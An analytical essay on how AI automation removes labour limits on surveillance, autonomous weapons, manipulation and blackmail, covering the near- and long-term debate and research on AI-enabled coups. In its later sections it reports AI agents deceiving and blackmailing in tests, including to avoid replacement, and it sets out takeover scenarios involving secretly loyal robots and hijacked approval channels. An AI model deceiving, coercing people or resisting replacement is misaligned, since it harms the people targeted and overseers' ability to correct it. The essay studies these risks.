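In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a suspect whose car police had tracked by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a separate opinion that, before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, so police rarely did it. In 2018 the Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past locations from a phone company. Courts can therefore replace a practical limit with a legal one, but this takes years and leaves gaps, such as the location data that US agencies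 can buy.

Public consultations relied on the same kind of limit, because each comment took someone a few minutes to write. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million with software that made up names. This happened before language models could word every comment differently, so AI makes existing methods of faking comments harder to detect.

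The laws of war judge each attack separately, so they don't depend on soldiers being scarce. But they do rely on soldiers to use their judgement and refuse plainly unlawful orders, a duty that a drone can't have. Blackmail is a crime however many people commit it, but the police can investigate only a limited number of cases. The FBI has fewer than 40,000 employees for all its work, less than half the number of extortion complaints it received in 2025.

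### Other limits and automated defences

Ending a shortage of people makes a harm grow only as far as the next limit allows. Suppose labour makes up a share *s* of the cost of a harm, and AI does all of that labour for nothing. The same budget then buys

1 ÷ (1 − s)

times as much. If a secret police spends 95% of its surveillance budget on people who listen and read, it can listen to 20 times as much. If drone operators account for 20% of what an army spends on drone attacks, it can afford only 1.25 times as many attacks. These shares are assumptions, but they show why the four harms need not grow together.

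Labour was not the main limit on drones in Ukraine. Onboard guidance helps drones hit their targets when jamming cuts the radio link, so armies would want it even if pilots worked for nothing. Automation also doesn't remove the need for factories to build each drone, or for blackmail victims to pay.

Political will limits surveillance and weapons more than it limits manipulation and blackmail. Many democracies could afford to read far more of their citizens' messages but choose not to. This limit overlaps with the need for labour, though, because part of it is the reluctance of officials, engineers and soldiers to do what a leader asks.

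Defenders can automate too. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on free end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, for about a billion people. Ukraine now uses small drones to ram attacking drones. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI that imitates an elderly woman and keeps telephone fraudsters talking to waste their time. It would do little against fraudsters who use software to make the calls.

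A defence also needs someone willing to run it. Banks protect their customers against fraud, but citizens have no such protector when their own government is watching them. Human Rights Watch found that a police app in Xinjiang treated the use of WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging service, as suspicious, so using a defence against surveillance became a reason to be watched.

The argument holds best where labour was most of the cost, as in reading records, holding private conversations on a large scale and blackmailing people who could pay only a little. It also holds for governments where people might have refused to do the work, such as killing civilians. It does not show that all four harms will grow at the same rate.

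### Human problems and AI problems

Some critics say that these are human problems rather than AI problems. They argue that people have always spied, killed, lied and extorted, and that an attack with a sharpened stone would not justify regulating stones. They think citizens should fix their laws and politics and leave the technology alone.

The critics are right that people are responsible for these harms, and often right that laws should target the act rather than the tool. A law against reading everyone's letters protects people equally well from clerks and from software. But the critics' argument would also rule out controls on nuclear material, since bombs, too, kill only when people decide to use them. Governments control enriched uranium because it is easier to control than people's intentions.

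Cost also changes what people do, even when their motives stay the same. Advertisers and swindlers who used the post had to pay for every letter. Email made each message almost free, so messages that would have lost money on paper became worth sending, and roughly half of all email is now spam. Reach has a similar effect, since a criminal can now threaten a teenager on another continent who would once have been safe from him.

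Lower costs can also create political pressure. A state that can watch only a few suspects doesn't have to decide whether to watch everyone. Once it can watch everyone, a minister who decides against it has to defend that choice if there is an attack.

The objection is weakest when nobody wanted the harm. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute made mistakes in setting up their test, but none of them told an agent to invent people and put pressure on a volunteer. People are still responsible for such cases, but preventing them requires changing how the system behaves, not only changing laws or politics.

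### How well "autonomous" fits

The four threats sometimes appear under the title "dangers of autonomous AI systems". The title fits autonomous weapons by definition, and it also fits an AI agent that starts blackmailing someone without instructions, but it fits surveillance poorly.

A law requiring a person to approve every action by an AI system that affects somebody else would stop weapons from choosing and attacking targets alone. An agent's blackmail message would go to a reviewer, who would probably stop it. Surveillance would hardly change, because officials in Xinjiang already decided what happened to the people the platform flagged. Manipulation could also continue, because a propagandist could quickly approve a thousand false comments.

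Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the same difference. Ford (2026) reports in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* that the company called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". That objection would apply even if a person checked every result.

"Autonomous" also suggests a machine that escapes its owner's control, whereas a secret police would want software that does exactly what it is told. Human supervision is little protection when the supervisors are the ones misusing the software. "Automated" describes all four threats better, and the argument about labour depends only on machines doing the work.

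### When, how certain and how large

Writers also call these dangers "near-term", to separate them from the dangers of AI systems far more capable than people. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, describes a dispute between "presentists", who want attention to go to existing AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that may come later. He thinks the more important division is between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society.

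Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the split a mistake. They argue that research, policies and partnerships that begin with present problems could affect how the long-term ones turn out, while people who study present problems could use the forecasting and emergency planning of those who study long-term ones. The talks on autonomous weapons may be an example, since diplomats who learn there how to check what a weapon's software does could use that knowledge in a later agreement on more powerful systems. Not everything would carry over, because a rule about which targets a drone may attack does nothing to make a superintelligent machine safe.

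Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examine what the two labels mean. They report that writers' usual examples of near-term issues include privacy and autonomous weapons. They then show that the labels mix four separate matters:

- Capabilities: whether the issue concerns current AI or much more advanced AI.
- Impacts: whether the effects come soon or much further in the future.
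- Certainty: how well people understand the issue and how speculative it is.
- Extremity: how large the harm could be.

Each of these is a matter of degree. Writers also switch between them, so one definition in the literature identifies near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. The four threats come out differently on each:

| Threat | Can current AI do it? | How long could the effects last? | How certain is the harm? | How large could it be? |
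|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Largely | Permanently, for the dead | Plausible but unverified where weapons choose targets | Mass killing |
| Mass surveillance | Yes | Decades, as in East Germany | Well documented | Lasting control of a country |
| Manipulation | Yes | Months after one conversation; unknown after repeated contact | Good evidence in experiments, little outside them | Unknown |
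| Blackmail | Yes | Years, for some victims | Well documented, though seldom with AI | Very many victims, few deaths |

"Near-term" therefore describes the technology fairly, but it poorly describes how long the effects could last or how serious they could be. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" lead researchers to neglect the long-term effects of current AI. They give changing privacy norms as an example. Surveillance that lets a government stay in power for generations would be a more extreme one.

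The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, as evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about it. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and useful it was to work on the problem in advance. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made that kind of argument when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

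The boundary between near-term and long-term issues has also moved. In 2020, an AI system that deceived or blackmailed people for its own purposes was a long-term issue, but researchers have since observed both behaviors in tests. People don't divide neatly into two camps either. Fortune (2026) points out that Amodei, whose essay deals at length with surveillance and autonomous weapons, had warned for years that powerful AI might escape human control.

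Sorting out the labels doesn't settle every disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept some tension between working on the most extreme harms and working on the best understood ones, and a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, proposes cooperating anyway through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from law in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Someone who fears police states and someone who fears uncontrollable machines could both sign a ban on weapons that hunt people, as supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines have done with a set of limits.

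Such an agreement lasts only while both sides want the same rule. Alliances are also risky for people who mainly fear superintelligence, because if they repeat warnings about deepfakes or biased software that turn out to be exaggerated, the public may not believe their other warnings. This is a good reason to check each claim on the list, but not to avoid the subject, because the evidence on surveillance is much firmer than any forecast about superintelligence.

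### Seizing power with few helpers

Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, have linked these threats to a larger danger, that a small group could use AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and Davidson explains it in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

Davidson starts with how coups work without AI. In a military coup, most soldiers want to avoid a bloody fight and end up on the winning side, according to a book by Naunihal Singh that Davidson finds fairly persuasive. The plotters therefore seize radio stations to convince the army that they have already won. A tenth of the army might be enough if the rest believe that everyone else has accepted the new rulers. But rulers still need the rest of society. Davidson mentions that a military government in Ghana handed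 power back after discontent became widespread.

Military coups are very rare in established democracies. Davidson worries more about executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. He thinks AI could help such a leader in two ways. The leader's group might control the most powerful AI systems and deny them to its opponents. It could also replace officials and soldiers, whose cooperation it would otherwise need, with machines that are far less likely to refuse orders.

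Davidson's most extreme example is soldiers. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to obey the law, so a president who attempted a coup would probably get little help from them. But Davidson says current law might allow a president to have military robots programmed simply to follow the president's orders. A coup could succeed even if only 10% of the robots were secretly loyal to the plotters, as long as the others did nothing during the constitutional crisis.

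In this account, autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might have refused, and automated surveillance would replace officials who might have objected. Propaganda could help keep opponents from organising. Blackmail has a smaller role, although a plotter could use it on judges and generals. Amodei's list of tools for seizing power, as The Decoder summarises it, includes strategic advice from AI instead of the blackmail on Russell's list.

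There are several objections to the argument:

- It depends on machines that do not exist yet. The war in Ukraine still takes hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and a ruler who had lost the public's cooperation, as in Ghana, would also have to replace engineers, doctors and tax officials.
- Opponents will have AI as well. The advantage depends on one group controlling much better systems than anyone else, and competing companies usually sell similar ones.
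- Leaders have carried out executive coups without AI, so human reluctance may be a weaker safeguard than the argument assumes.

The first of these is the strongest today, but it weakens as armies automate. Davidson can also reply, from his account of coups, that plotters can start before they are able to replace everybody, as long as they have enough machines to make resistance look hopeless. Competition among AI companies is a better protection, provided the army does not buy all its robots from a single supplier or let one office control their instructions.

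A government could also program the robots to obey the law instead of a person. This would stop plainly illegal orders, but constitutional crises often start because two sides disagree about what the law means. Somebody would have to decide whose interpretation the robots follow, and that person would hold the power the rule was supposed to limit.

### Weapons in the hands of a machine

In *Human Compatible* (p. 113), Russell imagines a superintelligent machine arming itself with killer robots, which would become "physical extensions of a global control system". The machine would need aims that conflict with people's, access to the weapons' software, and enough skill to stop the owners from shutting the weapons down.

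A machine able to do all this might hardly need the weapons if it were far more capable than people. It could order parts, persuade people to build things, or attack power grids and banks, and banning killer robots might then make little difference to the outcome. But a less capable machine might win only if millions of armed drones already existed, so the weapons would make a smaller lead in intelligence dangerous.

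Autonomy could make takeover harder in one respect, because a drone that attacks without a data link has no connection for an intruder to hijack after takeoff. If a fleet waits for human approval over a network, an intruder could use that network to send false approvals. Requiring human control therefore helps against loss of control only if the channel is secure. An intruder who can alter the software before launch could take over either kind of weapon.

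The other three threats could help such a machine too. A system with no body has to get people to act for it. It could pay, deceive or threaten them, and use records of their lives to choose whom to approach. Agents have used deception and blackmail in tests, but for small purposes such as getting code approved or avoiding replacement. These cases show that an agent can deceive or blackmail without being told to, but not that one would seek power over a country.

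Measures against loss of control can make a coup easier. A machine that always obeys the person in charge is less likely to turn on its owners, but it would also obey a president who wanted to overthrow the constitution. A machine that may refuse orders could stop him, but people would have to trust its judgement about when to refuse. A coup can also make loss of control more likely, because plotters who replace soldiers and officials with AI remove the people who might have noticed if the AI stopped obeying.
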